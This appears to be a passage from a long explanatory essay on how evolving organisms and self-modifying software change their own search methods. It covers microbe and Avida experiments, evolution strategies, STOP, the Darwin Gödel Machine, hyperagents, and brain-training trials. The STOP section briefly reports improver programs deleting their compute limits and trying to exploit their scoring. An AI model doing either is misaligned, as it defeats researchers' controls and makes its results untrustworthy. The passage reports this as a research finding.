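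These mutations can spread because they are beneficial in themselves, so evolvability can rise without any selection for it. In simulated evolution on the measured landscapes, runs with at least one such mutation were about 7 to 8 percent ahead after three steps, measured by fitness gained for the protein and by fitness reached for the RNA. They were also less likely to get stuck on a low peak. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the measurements cover just three positions in the protein and ten in the RNA, and Wagner notes that mutations elsewhere in the molecules might behave differently.

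### How far the search itself changed

The mutators are a clear case of tuning. Wagner's mutations, by contrast, leave the rate and manner of mutation unchanged but give the cell a genotype with better neighboring genotypes. Yudkowsky placed this kind of feedback on the object level. The winning strains that Woods and colleagues revived may be another example, if their advantage came from how their existing mutations interacted with later ones.

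The *Pseudomonas* switch is harder to classify. It raised a mutation rate, which could count as tuning, but only at one place in the genome, so it also changed which variants the lineage produced. The ancestor reached each form through mutations scattered across dozens of genes, many of them irreversible, whereas its descendants usually did so by adding or removing a repeat. Selection had replaced most of the procedure that generates candidates for this one problem, which counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a jumper whose legs never change. The lineage still searched for solutions to every other problem much as its ancestor had.

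Recombination is a wholly different search method, and Cooper's results show that it can be a better one. But Cooper supplied the plasmid, and the yeast inherited their sexual machinery from distant ancestors. The experiments therefore show how much a new method helps a population that already has it. They can't show how likely selection is to produce such a method, and the yeast that stopped mating suggest that selection may not even preserve one.

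These experiments also can't settle how rare such inventions are. None of the populations evolved anything as elaborate as sex from scratch, but 73,000 generations in twelve laboratory populations is a tiny sample of what microbes have done over billions of years. It is easier to investigate how strong selection among lineages has to be. Barnett and colleagues removed every lineage that missed a deadline, which is about as strict as selection can get. Experimenters could replace only some of the lineages that fail, or change the environment at irregular intervals, to find out how much weaker selection can be before a switch like this no longer evolves.

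## Evolution experiments with simulated organisms

Mutation rates rose and later fell in some of Lenski's *E. coli* populations, but nobody knows whether any of those rates was a good one. To find out, a microbiologist would have to keep identical populations at a dozen or more fixed mutation rates for thousands of generations and compare how well they adapted, which would be extremely hard with bacteria. With simulated organisms, a researcher can set the mutation rate directly, measure which rate is best, and then see whether populations evolve that rate.

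### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a software platform in which short computer programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves and compete for space. Each organism's genome is a list of instructions, some of which make it copy the list line by line and then divide. Copying errors, or mutations, sometimes put a wrong instruction into the offspring's genome. The offspring replaces a randomly chosen organism, so programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

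Organisms can also get extra computing time by performing logical operations that the researchers chose to reward, such as marking the positions where two strings of ones and zeros match. The ancestor can't perform any of these operations. The fitness landscape is rugged because each operation requires several instructions in the right order, and a change that helps with one operation may disrupt another or slow down copying.

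### The best mutation rate and the rate that evolves

Clune, Misevic, Lenski and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, began by measuring the best mutation rate. They tried 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, and ran 50 populations of 3,600 organisms at each rate for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per genome. At that rate, with a genome of 100 instructions, fewer than one offspring in a hundred is an exact copy of its parent. But the lowest rate gave the highest fitness for the first 50 generations, and 4.6 was best only from about generation 230.

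The researchers then let the mutation rate evolve. Each organism inherited its parent's rate, with a 50% chance of a slight change at each replication. Some populations started at 10, above the best rate, and others at 0.001, below it. In the populations that started at 10, the rate fell past the best rate and ended far below it. In those that started at 0.001, it rose for a time but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate.

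Populations with evolving mutation rates also ended up much less fit than those fixed at the best rate. On a scale where each unit is a tenfold increase in fitness over the ancestor, the fixed-rate populations reached 14.45. Populations with evolving rates reached 4.61 if the rates started high and 1.23 if they started low. Clune and colleagues report that rates also evolved to be too low with a different ancestor, with more or fewer rewarded operations, and with periodic changes in which operations earned rewards, though they did not publish the data from these checks.

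### Why the lower rate wins

To see why selection did not preserve the mutation rate that was best for the population, the researchers had two otherwise identical strains compete, one that mutated at that rate and one that never mutated. The strain that never mutated drove the other extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs. Strains with mutation rates of 1 and 2.2 also won every time, but took up to 800 generations.

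A simple calculation shows how this can happen so fast. Suppose harmful mutations reduce the high-rate strain's growth by a fifth in each generation. After 40 generations, its numbers relative to its rival's will have fallen more than 7,000-fold. Its useful mutations might have made up for this loss after a few hundred generations, but in a population of only 3,600, the strain dies out before then.

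Clune and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on valleys in the fitness landscape, which are regions of lower fitness between peaks. They could not remove these from the ordinary Avida landscape, so they built a simpler one. Each genome had ten sites, each either A or B, and fitness depended only on the number of Bs. The season changed every 300 generations, switching Bs between useful and harmful, so populations always had something to adapt to. To create a valley, the researchers gave organisms with intermediate numbers of Bs the lowest possible fitness.

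With no valley, or a narrow one, evolution tuned its own search successfully, and populations evolved a rate close to the best. They became slightly fitter than populations fixed at the best rate, which suggests that adjusting the rate along the way helped slightly. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, eventually to orders of magnitude below the best.

A wide fitness valley lengthens the wait for the next useful mutation. If crossing it takes three changes in a single replication, halving the mutation rate cuts the chance of crossing to about an eighth of what it was. A lower rate therefore lengthens the wait, which gives organisms with even lower rates more time to spread.

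The researchers used another contest to confirm that waiting was important, between a strain with the best rate for a fairly wide valley and one with a quarter of that rate. When all the organisms started on the same low peak, the low-rate strain took over in 24 of 250 runs. When one organism from the high-rate strain started on the far side of the valley, the low-rate strain never took over. Even 24 wins in 250 could matter in the main experiment, because the populations went through 50 changes of season and each one gave a lower rate another chance.

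An earlier model by Gerrish and colleagues had predicted the opposite problem, in which asexual populations evolve ever higher mutation rates until they die out. Clune and colleagues think this prediction assumes a smooth landscape and that a runaway rise should not occur on a rugged one.

### Two routes to evolvability

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used Avida to study evolution in alternating environments. One environment rewarded three operations and penalized three others, and the other did the reverse. Populations of up to 22,500 organisms evolved for about 30,000 generations while the environment switched every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. Other populations stayed in one environment throughout or had the rewards redrawn at random about every 30 generations.

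In the first set of runs, the mutation rate was fixed. The researchers took the most common genotype at the end of each run, made every possible mutant one or two changes away (more than three million), and counted those perfectly suited to the other environment. The median count was about 45,800 after switches every 30 generations, about 4,600 after switches every 300 generations, 16 after random changes, and 1 in a constant environment. Selection had moved the populations on the 30-generation schedule to parts of the landscape where one or two mutations could adapt an organism from one environment to the other. Like the repeat that *Pseudomonas* evolved, this position helps only with demands that the lineage has met before.

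The second route was the mutation rate. When Kumawat and colleagues let the rate evolve from 0.001 per instruction, it fell to about 0.000007 in a constant environment but stayed at about 0.0009 when the environment switched every 30 generations. The rate also stayed high when the environment changed randomly, but it collapsed when the switches came every 3 generations. In populations that started at 0.0001, the rate nearly doubled with switches every 30 generations. These switches therefore mostly prevented a collapse rather than causing a large rise, and the populations had not settled on a single rate by the end.

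To test what each route was good for, the researchers moved the evolved organisms to an environment that rewarded 127 unfamiliar operations. Organisms from the fixed-rate runs did about equally well regardless of which environment they had come from. Among organisms whose rates had evolved, those from the 30-generation schedule typically learned about 42 operations and those from the 3-generation schedule about 18, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. The researchers then gave the evolved rates to organisms from the fixed-rate runs, which produced the same differences. Returning the other organisms to the ancestral rate removed the differences. The nearby mutants thus helped in familiar environments, while the higher mutation rate helped in new ones.

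Kumawat and colleagues contrast their result with the 2008 study because the mutation rate that evolved was close to the one that gave populations the most mutants suited to the other environment. Clune and colleagues used a different test in 2008, defining the best rate as the one that led to the highest fitness in the long run. A rate of 0.0009 per instruction is about 0.09 per genome, roughly a fiftieth of the best rate in the 2008 study. The best long-run rate may differ between the two setups, but Kumawat and colleagues did not measure it in theirs, so the two findings are compatible.

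### The same schedule on other landscapes

Both of these studies used only a few environments. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) compared 105 pairs of environments to see which effects were general. The organisms were rows of 22 simulated cells controlled by a network of genes. The network produced a pattern as the organism developed, and fitness depended on how closely this pattern matched a target. The target switched between two patterns every 300 generations, and the mutation rate was fixed.

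The researchers studied 15 of the pairs closely. In two of them, mutants suited to the new target became more common among the offspring born just after a switch, much as in Avida. In two others, a single genotype came to produce both patterns, using the starting state of its cells as a cue, so it needed no new mutation. Some of these networks also produced the right pattern from starting states they had not been exposed to. In many of the remaining pairs, evolvability did not rise by any of the researchers' measures. They concluded that the evolution of evolvability was "not predictable from the selection regime alone".

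Switching environments sometimes helped populations reach higher peaks and sometimes kept them on lower ones, depending on where the first environment left them. In one pair of environments, populations entered the second on a slope, where many mutations improved them. In another pair, they entered it on a wide plateau, where almost no mutation made any difference, and they did worse than populations that had started from random genotypes. Populations in changing environments generally had higher average fitness, and their organisms withstood mutation better. These two effects were much more consistent than the effect on which peaks populations reached.

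### A rise without competition

In all these experiments, organisms that coped better with their environment left more descendants. Lehman and Stanley (2013) argue in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* that evolvability can rise without this selection pressure. They use "evolvability" to mean the capacity to produce heritable variation, useful or not.

In the simplest model, each organism occupies a square on a grid, which represents a niche, or way of making a living. Each organism's evolvability is its probability of moving to a neighboring square, which can drift up or down. No organism has an advantage over another, so the average probability across the population stays about the same. But organisms that move more often spread farther from the starting square. For example, suppose 90 organisms remain on the starting square with a 4 percent chance of moving, while ten with an 8 percent chance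 have each reached a square of their own. The average is 4.4 percent per organism but about 7.6 percent per occupied square. A biologist who sampled one organism from each niche would wrongly conclude that the population's evolvability had risen.

Lehman and Stanley then started with one organism, gave every organism two offspring, and let only five organisms live on each square. The average across the whole population rose too. An organism that reached an empty square had room for its descendants, while offspring that landed on a full square died. The same happened with simulated robots in a maze, where a robot's niche was the place it ended up.

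It is debatable whether this is evolution without selection, since organisms that moved more did leave more descendants, though not by outperforming their neighbors at anything. The effect also depends on expansion, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge they would expect no rise if all niches were full from the start.

### An organism that describes its own processor

In Avida, mutation can change an organism's program but not the simulated processor that runs it. Yudkowsky called this arrangement a protected interpreter. *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms* (Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv, 2003) describes another platform, Physis, in which the processor can also evolve. Each organism's genome includes a description of its processor, which lists the storage components and defines each instruction as a short sequence of more basic ones.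 The organism first builds the processor from this description, then uses it to run the rest of the genome. The description can mutate because the organism copies it along with the rest of its genome.

The researchers ran five populations for a few thousand generations in each of two setups, one that rewarded only fast copying and one that also rewarded calculations. Processors with other components appeared but never spread, and at least 90 percent of organisms always had the original structure. The number of instructions also showed no lasting change. Their definitions changed a great deal, especially where calculations were rewarded, because the ancestor had no instructions for reading or writing data and its descendants had to evolve them. These organisms evolved to perform the same calculations as organisms with fixed processors, and the researchers saw no difference in the two groups'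 potential to evolve.

The genome refers to instructions by number, which may explain part of this. A number that is too high wraps around to the beginning. The ancestor had 14 instructions, numbered 0 to 13, and number 13 made it divide. If a mutation removed one of the others, 13 would wrap around to 0, and the organism would run its first instruction where it should have divided. Changing the number of instructions can therefore alter the meaning of many parts of the genome at once, whereas changing one definition affects only the places that use that instruction. So even when evolution can edit its interpreter, most edits of some kinds may be too harmful to last. Physis also has a fixed layer, the basic instructions from which organisms build their definitions.

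### How long the benefit takes to arrive

Timing explains much of the disagreement among these results. In *Lineage selection leads to evolvability at large population sizes*, Virgo, Agmon and Fernando argue that selection among lineages becomes strong when a type takes about as long to spread through the population as the population takes to adapt. In the 2008 contests, the strain that never mutated needed fewer than 40 generations to take over, while the best mutation rate needed about 230 to show its advantage. On the landscape without valleys, the next useful mutation was only one step away, so a higher mutation rate became an advantage sooner.

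Switching the environment every 30 generations also makes the benefit arrive sooner, because lineages that cannot produce the other form soon fall behind. Switching every 300 generations gives organisms that resist mutation long stable periods in which to spread, while switching every 3 probably leaves a newly favored mutant too little time to spread before conditions reverse. But Petak and colleagues got different outcomes with the same schedule, so a suitable schedule is not enough. The landscape must also contain genotypes that are a short mutational step from the other form, and the population must be able to reach them.

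### What the simulations leave out

The simulated organisms reproduce asexually, which should make high mutation rates easier to evolve, so the failure in the 2008 experiments is more striking. However, accurate copying doesn't slow these organisms down, but it may slow down a real virus. Clune and colleagues expect that such a slowdown would raise the evolved mutation rate, but would bring it to the best value only by luck. Their populations were also tiny by bacterial standards. A much larger population would more often produce several mutations at once and so cross a fitness valley. Clune and colleagues leave the effect of population size open.

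Kumawat and colleagues note that their organisms cannot sense the environment, so, unlike many real organisms, they cannot switch forms without mutating. The two environments also favored opposite traits, which ruled out generalists that might otherwise have won.

The researchers also restricted how the search could change. In both Avida studies, genomes had a fixed length and mutations could only replace one instruction with another, so an extra repeat like the one in *Pseudomonas* could not have arisen. Sex could not have arisen either.

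## Experiments with software that changes its own search method

Computer scientists have built programs that can change far more of their own search method than Avida's organisms could. Some can change the code that proposes the changes. Because people wrote these programs, we can list exactly which parts can change and which stay fixed.

### Step sizes that evolve

An evolution strategy is a simple search method for problems with numerical answers, such as finding the wing shape with the least drag. It adds random noise, whose typical size is called the step size, σ, to its current best answer, x, and keeps the new version if it scores better. Large steps help while x is far from the best possible answer and small steps help with fine adjustments, so no single step size is best for the whole search.

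In 1973 Ingo Rechenberg proposed a rule for adjusting σ during the search. If more than a fifth of recent changes were improvements, the program increases σ, and if fewer were, it reduces σ. Hans-Paul Schwefel then let σ itself evolve. In his version, each candidate answer carries its own step size, which mutates before the answer does:

σ′ = σ × e^(τz)

x′ = x + σ′ × random noise

Here z is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the constant τ controls how much σ can change at once. A step size survives if it produces a good answer, much as a mutator allele spreads along with a useful mutation. The formula, τ and the scoring of answers stay fixed.

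Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved that this sort of tuning can trap a search. He analyzed a strategy that increases its step size σ after each improvement, shrinks it after each failure, and never accepts a worse answer. Once this strategy reaches the top of a low peak, it can reach a higher peak across a valley only in a single jump. Each failed jump shrinks σ, which makes a long enough jump less likely on the next try.

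Suppose the chance of a successful jump starts at 10 percent and halves after each failure. The chances add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 percent, so the search has at most a 20 percent chance of ever escaping. If the chance stayed at 10 percent, the search would eventually escape. Rudolph showed that the chances shrink too fast for escape to be certain even when the noise comes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large jumps much more often than a normal distribution does.

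Valleys caused similar trouble in Avida, where selection favored mutation rates too low to cross them. Rudolph considered shrinking σ more slowly, which guarantees an escape but makes the search very slow at fine adjustments. He thought it might be better to occasionally add a candidate from a fixed distribution that the self-tuning can't alter.

Schwefel's formula has a different flaw, a bias in its random multiplier. The multiplier e^(τz) is as likely to be below 1 as above it, but its average is above 1 (about 1.13 if τ is 0.5). Omeradzic and Beyer, in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies*, found that on a test function with many peaks, this bias could stop σ from adapting, so the search never settled on an answer. They suggest drawing σ from a normal distribution instead. The strategy could not have corrected this itself, because its formula for changing σ doesn't mutate.

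### Learning rates that learn

Programmers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error downhill instead of trying random changes. Each step subtracts the gradient (the slope at the current point), multiplied by a learning rate, from the network's weights. Training is slow if the rate is too low and overshoots the minimum if it is too high.

Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, let gradient descent adjust its own learning rate, using an idea that dates back to 1999. Before each step after the first, the program updates the rate:

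new rate = old rate + κ × (latest gradient × previous gradient)

The constant κ controls how quickly the rate changes. If the last two gradients have the same sign, the search is still heading in the same direction and could have taken a larger step, so the rate rises. If the signs differ, the search has overshot and the rate falls.

Take the function f(x) = x²/2, whose lowest point is at 0 and whose gradient at any point is x itself. Starting from x = 1 with a rate of 0.1 and κ = 0.1, the first three steps are:

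| Step | Adjusted rate | x with adjusted rate | x with fixed rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.543 | 0.729 |

Before the second step, for instance, the last two gradients are 0.9 and 1, so the rate rises by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

In one of Chandra and colleagues' tests, a network trained at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 reached 77.5 percent accuracy. When the software started at 0.01 but adjusted the rate during training, accuracy reached 88.4 percent in about the same time. The rate ended at 0.145, and ordinary training at a fixed 0.145 reached 88.8 percent. The adjustment therefore found a better learning rate, but it did no better than ordinary gradient descent at that rate.

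Someone still has to choose κ. A second tuner can adjust κ by the same rule, a third can adjust the second, and so on, but a person always has to set the value at the top. Chandra and colleagues found that the taller the stack, the less its performance depends on that value. Because every level follows the same rule, however, adding levels never produces a different kind of search. The tuners also contain no information about which values make sense. Some settings must stay between 0 and 1, so the researchers had to build in limits to keep a tuner from pushing them outside that range and crashing the program.

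### Learned search rules

Researchers can also replace the whole rule with a learned optimizer, a program, often a neural network, that takes in gradients and produces changes to another network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training a learned optimizer usually requires a hand-designed one. In 2021 Luke Metz and colleagues instead used learned optimizers to train learned optimizers, starting from random ones. They guided the process with population-based training, which keeps and varies the better performers. The rule for changing weights could therefore improve itself, but the procedure for selecting the better performers stayed fixed.

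In *Nature* in 2025, Oh and colleagues reported that a computer, rather than a person, had found learning rules for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. An outer training process adjusted the rules according to how well programs learned with them. This fully replaces the search method, but the outer process that replaces it does not change.

### An improver applied to itself

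Language models made it practical for software to rewrite ordinary computer code, including its own. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, the researchers could run it on its own code:

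new improver = old improver applied to (old improver, score)

An improver's score measured how well it improved solutions to ordinary tasks. In the main task, each string of ten bits had a label showing whether certain hidden positions contained an odd number of ones. Some labels were wrong, and the solution had to predict the labels of new strings.

Average performance on new examples of this task rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One likely reason for the drop is that each improver produces the next, so a mistake in one round can spoil later rounds. Even with GPT-4, not every round helped, because an improver that is better at ordinary tasks isn't always better at improving itself.

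Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, without further changes, on five new kinds of task. It did better than the original improver on all five, but the size of the gain varied widely. It scored 75 percent against the original's 21 percent on a logic problem, and 22.1 percent against 20.6 percent on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

The language model, the scoring and the number of rounds stayed fixed. The researchers first put the limits on computing resources in the improver's instructions, but later versions of the improver deleted those limits and tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function, which the improver couldn't edit.

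### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system works on coding agents, each consisting of a trained neural network whose weights stay fixed and a Python program that lets the network run commands and edit files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate model reads a record of the agent's failed attempts at programming problems and suggests one improvement. The agent edits its own code to carry out the suggestion, and the system tests the new version. Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the tests should also get better at editing itself.

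The archive keeps every version that can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

where a is the share of problems it solves and n is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent that solves half the problems has a weight of 0.5 at first, but only 0.1 once it has produced four working versions. An agent that solves a fifth of the problems and has produced none has a weight of about 0.05. The search therefore concentrates on strong agents without abandoning weak ones.

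Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems to fix in open-source software, while Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part disabled.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
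| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

These scores come from samples of each benchmark. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, so the sample score probably overstated the winning agent's performance.

When the starting agent made every change, the improving process stayed fixed, but scores on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. They rose by 30 with the full system, so roughly a third of the gain depended on having improved agents do the editing. On Polyglot, the share was about two-fifths. More direct evidence that the agents got better at changing themselves is that 51 percent of the new versions in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made every change. Repeating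 a SWE-bench run would have taken about two more weeks. But three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so chance is unlikely to explain its ten-point lead there over the version in which only the starting agent made changes.

The archive mattered even more. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, so the search passed through worse agents to reach a better one. Most of the useful changes were practical. The starting agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, whereas later agents could replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best one.

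The SWE-bench result has since become harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable, and acknowledged that the benchmark was probably in the models' training data. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this subset and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

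The starting and final agents used the same model, so the model's familiarity with the problems can't by itself explain the rise. But better tools may have helped it reproduce fixes from its training data. The model that suggested improvements also had access to the benchmark's hidden tests, though the researchers found no hard-coded answers. The best evidence against these explanations is that the agent developed on SWE-bench also did better on Polyglot, which is less well known and less likely to be in the training data. It scored 28.9 percent there, about twice the starting agent's 14.2 percent.

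### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents, what it kept in the archive, or the instructions for diagnosing failures. Some of its successors also have fixed procedures like these. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This resembles the selection among lineages in Barnett and colleagues' *Pseudomonas* experiment. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

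*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems whose modification procedure is itself editable: Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own code as it runs, and Hyperagents.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond programming. The earlier system relied on the fact that solving programming problems and editing an agent take similar skills. But an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing code. A hyperagent therefore contains a task program and an improvement program, and the improvement program can rewrite both.

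The researchers ran hyperagents on two new jobs at once. In one, the program predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practiced on rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to design one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. These are median scores from five runs of 100 rounds:

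| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Starting improvement program makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from zero on paper decisions exaggerates the improvement. The starting program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a program that accepted nearly every paper would be right about half the time. The hyperagents' advantage over the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit is that they did about as well without a person rewriting the improvement instructions for each new task. On Polyglot, their score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

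The improvement programs added ways to keep track of their own work. One began saving scores and conclusions to a file that later versions could read. This changed how the system searched, because the starting program had no such memory. In its notes, the program recorded that version 55 had judged papers too harshly, with 63 percent accuracy, and that version 64 was more balanced, at 61 percent. Version 66 overcorrected, accepting 94 percent of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 percent. The program then set stricter criteria for rejection and planned to combine the strengths of versions 55 and 64.

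In the main experiments, hyperagents could not alter the frozen model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the choice of parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these partly for safety and partly so that the system couldn't cheat. If it could edit the scoring, for example, it could get a perfect score by marking every answer correct.

In one experiment, the researchers let hyperagents change how the system chose parents. The average score on the two jobs was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 when the choice started out random but the hyperagents could rewrite the method, and 0.532 with the researchers' own formula. These differences were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the system could improve on the researchers' formula.

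### Models that update their own weights

None of the systems in the last three sections change the language model's weights, but other systems do. In a 2017 project, David Silver and colleagues trained neural networks to superhuman strength at Go and chess by having them play against themselves. The networks produced their own training games, but humans designed the learning algorithm, and it stayed fixed.

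A language model can also produce its own training data. In STaR, an earlier system from Zelikman and colleagues, a model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. In SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models, 2025), the model writes material for its own next update, and reinforcement learning rewards it for material that improves its later performance. The model can therefore get better at writing its own training material, as well as at the tasks.

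These systems change something deeper than the code around the model, since the new weights affect everything the model does. But people still write the rule that turns training data into new weights. Such a model is like a person who learns to choose better books but whose neurons still learn in the same way.

### Whether the gains carry over and build up

The hyperagent experiments come close to a fair comparison between an old search method and a new one. Zhang and colleagues took improvement programs that had evolved on tasks involving paper decisions and robot rewards, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds on the new task of grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Their median gain was 0.63. The original improvement program and agents from the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine typically gained nothing.

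The researchers also tested each evolved half of the hyperagents with the original version of the other half. The evolved improvement program gained 0.62 when applied to the original task program, while the original improvement program gained only 0.10 when applied to the evolved task program. Most of the benefit therefore came from a better search method rather than a better starting point.

This is the strongest evidence here that software can improve its own search in a way that carries over to a new kind of task. However, an evolved program could call the language model more often in each round, up to a time limit, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared the methods with equal computing resources. The graders also initially scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format. A human-designed grader scored 0.67, slightly better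 than the evolved programs' 0.63.

It is less clear that improvements build on one another. If they do, a system that starts with a better improvement program should pull ahead over time. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents change themselves for 200 rounds on the grading job. Those that had already evolved on other jobs reached 0.64, compared with 0.61 for those that started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience may have saved time without raising the final score by much.

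Progress also leveled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers suggest that this may be because the tasks and scoring never changed. They also note that raising a score from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than raising it from 0 to 0.1, so a system's scores could rise more slowly even while it gets better at searching. Scores would also rise more slowly if the system had run out of useful changes, and the experiments don't show which explanation is right. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still finding better agents late in its run, but nobody knows how long this would have continued. None of these systems has shown sustained acceleration.

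### How much the frozen model contributes

Changing the model is one way to estimate its contribution. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 14.2 percent of the problems with the model o3-mini, and 80 rounds of self-modification raised this to 30.7 percent. The starting agent solved 32.0 percent when the researchers switched its model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evolved agent solved 33.3 percent with Claude, so the evolved code added little with that model. Many of the changes may have made up for weaknesses that Claude didn't have.

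On SWE-bench, by contrast, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of the problems with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent with the same model. Without the evolved tools, the newer model did no better than the old one. The model and the code around it therefore limit each other, and which limit matters more depends on the task.

The model also supplies most of the ideas. When hyperagents rewrote how the system chose parents, every run arrived at a version of the upper confidence bound rule, a well-known formula that gives a bonus to options the search has rarely tried. The improvers in STOP used genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, also standard methods, and all of these were probably in the language models' training data. But some of GPT-4's proposals resembled techniques that researchers published only after its training data ended, so it may not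 have copied them all.

The fixed level in these systems includes a language model that proposes nearly every change, so it does much of the optimizing, unlike the machine code in Yudkowsky's example. In that respect the systems are closer to his picture of humans, and a hyperagent's memory file is like a scientist's notebook. To go further, a system would have to improve the process that trains the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper raises the possibility of agents rewriting their own training code to produce a new model, but leaves this for future work because training one takes so much computing power.

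## Randomized trials of mental training

A hyperagent can rewrite its own improvement program, but people can't edit their brains directly, so anyone who wants to think better usually has to practice something and hope the benefit extends to other tasks. Psychologists have tested many kinds of practice. Some are meant to enlarge a general capacity, such as working memory. Others teach a method for one kind of task, or try to change how people habitually judge evidence or interpret events.

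Many of these trials report their results as an effect size, Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

g = (average gain of trained group − average gain of control group) ÷ standard deviation of scores before training

The standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points, so an effect size (g) of 0.2 would equal three points. A program meant to improve thinking in general has to produce far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the ones practiced.

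### Training a general capacity

In *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), Adrian Owen and colleagues recruited viewers of a BBC science program, 11,430 of whom took part. For six weeks they practiced online for at least ten minutes a day, three days a week. One group worked on reasoning and planning, another played a mixture of memory, attention and arithmetic games like those in commercial programs, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trained groups got much better at their games but did hardly any better than the controls on four other tests. On a test of how many digits people could remember, one trained group gained three-hundredths of a digit and the control group gained two-tenths. Another test, which asked people to learn new pairings of objects and places, roughly measured learning itself, and its results suggested that practice hadn't improved it.

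Defenders of brain training could reply that ten minutes of easy games is too little. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had used a harder task, the dual n-back, in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008). A square keeps changing position while a voice reads out letters, and the player has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. If the player does well, n goes up. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that volunteers practiced for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They then outscored the control groups on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Training accounted for 7 percent of the variation in scores, and those who trained for longer gained more.

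However, the control groups did no training, and people who have spent weeks on a brain-training program may try harder on the final test. Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues showed how much this might matter in *Placebo effects in cognitive training* (2016). They recruited 25 people with a flyer promising cognitive enhancement and 25 with a flyer that only invited people to join a study. After one hour of the same training, the first group's scores on intelligence tests rose by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while the second group's didn't. Since people chose which flyer to answer, the two groups may have differed from the start, but an hour of practice is very unlikely to have made anyone that much more intelligent.

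An active control group, which does something else that is demanding and plausible, solves much of this problem. Thomas Redick and colleagues used one in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (2013). Their volunteers did 20 sessions of either dual n-back or a visual search task that also got harder as they improved, and a third group did no training. Both trained groups improved at their own task, but neither gained on the tests of intelligence or working memory. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes a similar trial that compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with practice at tracking moving objects. The gains on the practiced tasks lasted at least six months but did not carry over to anything else.

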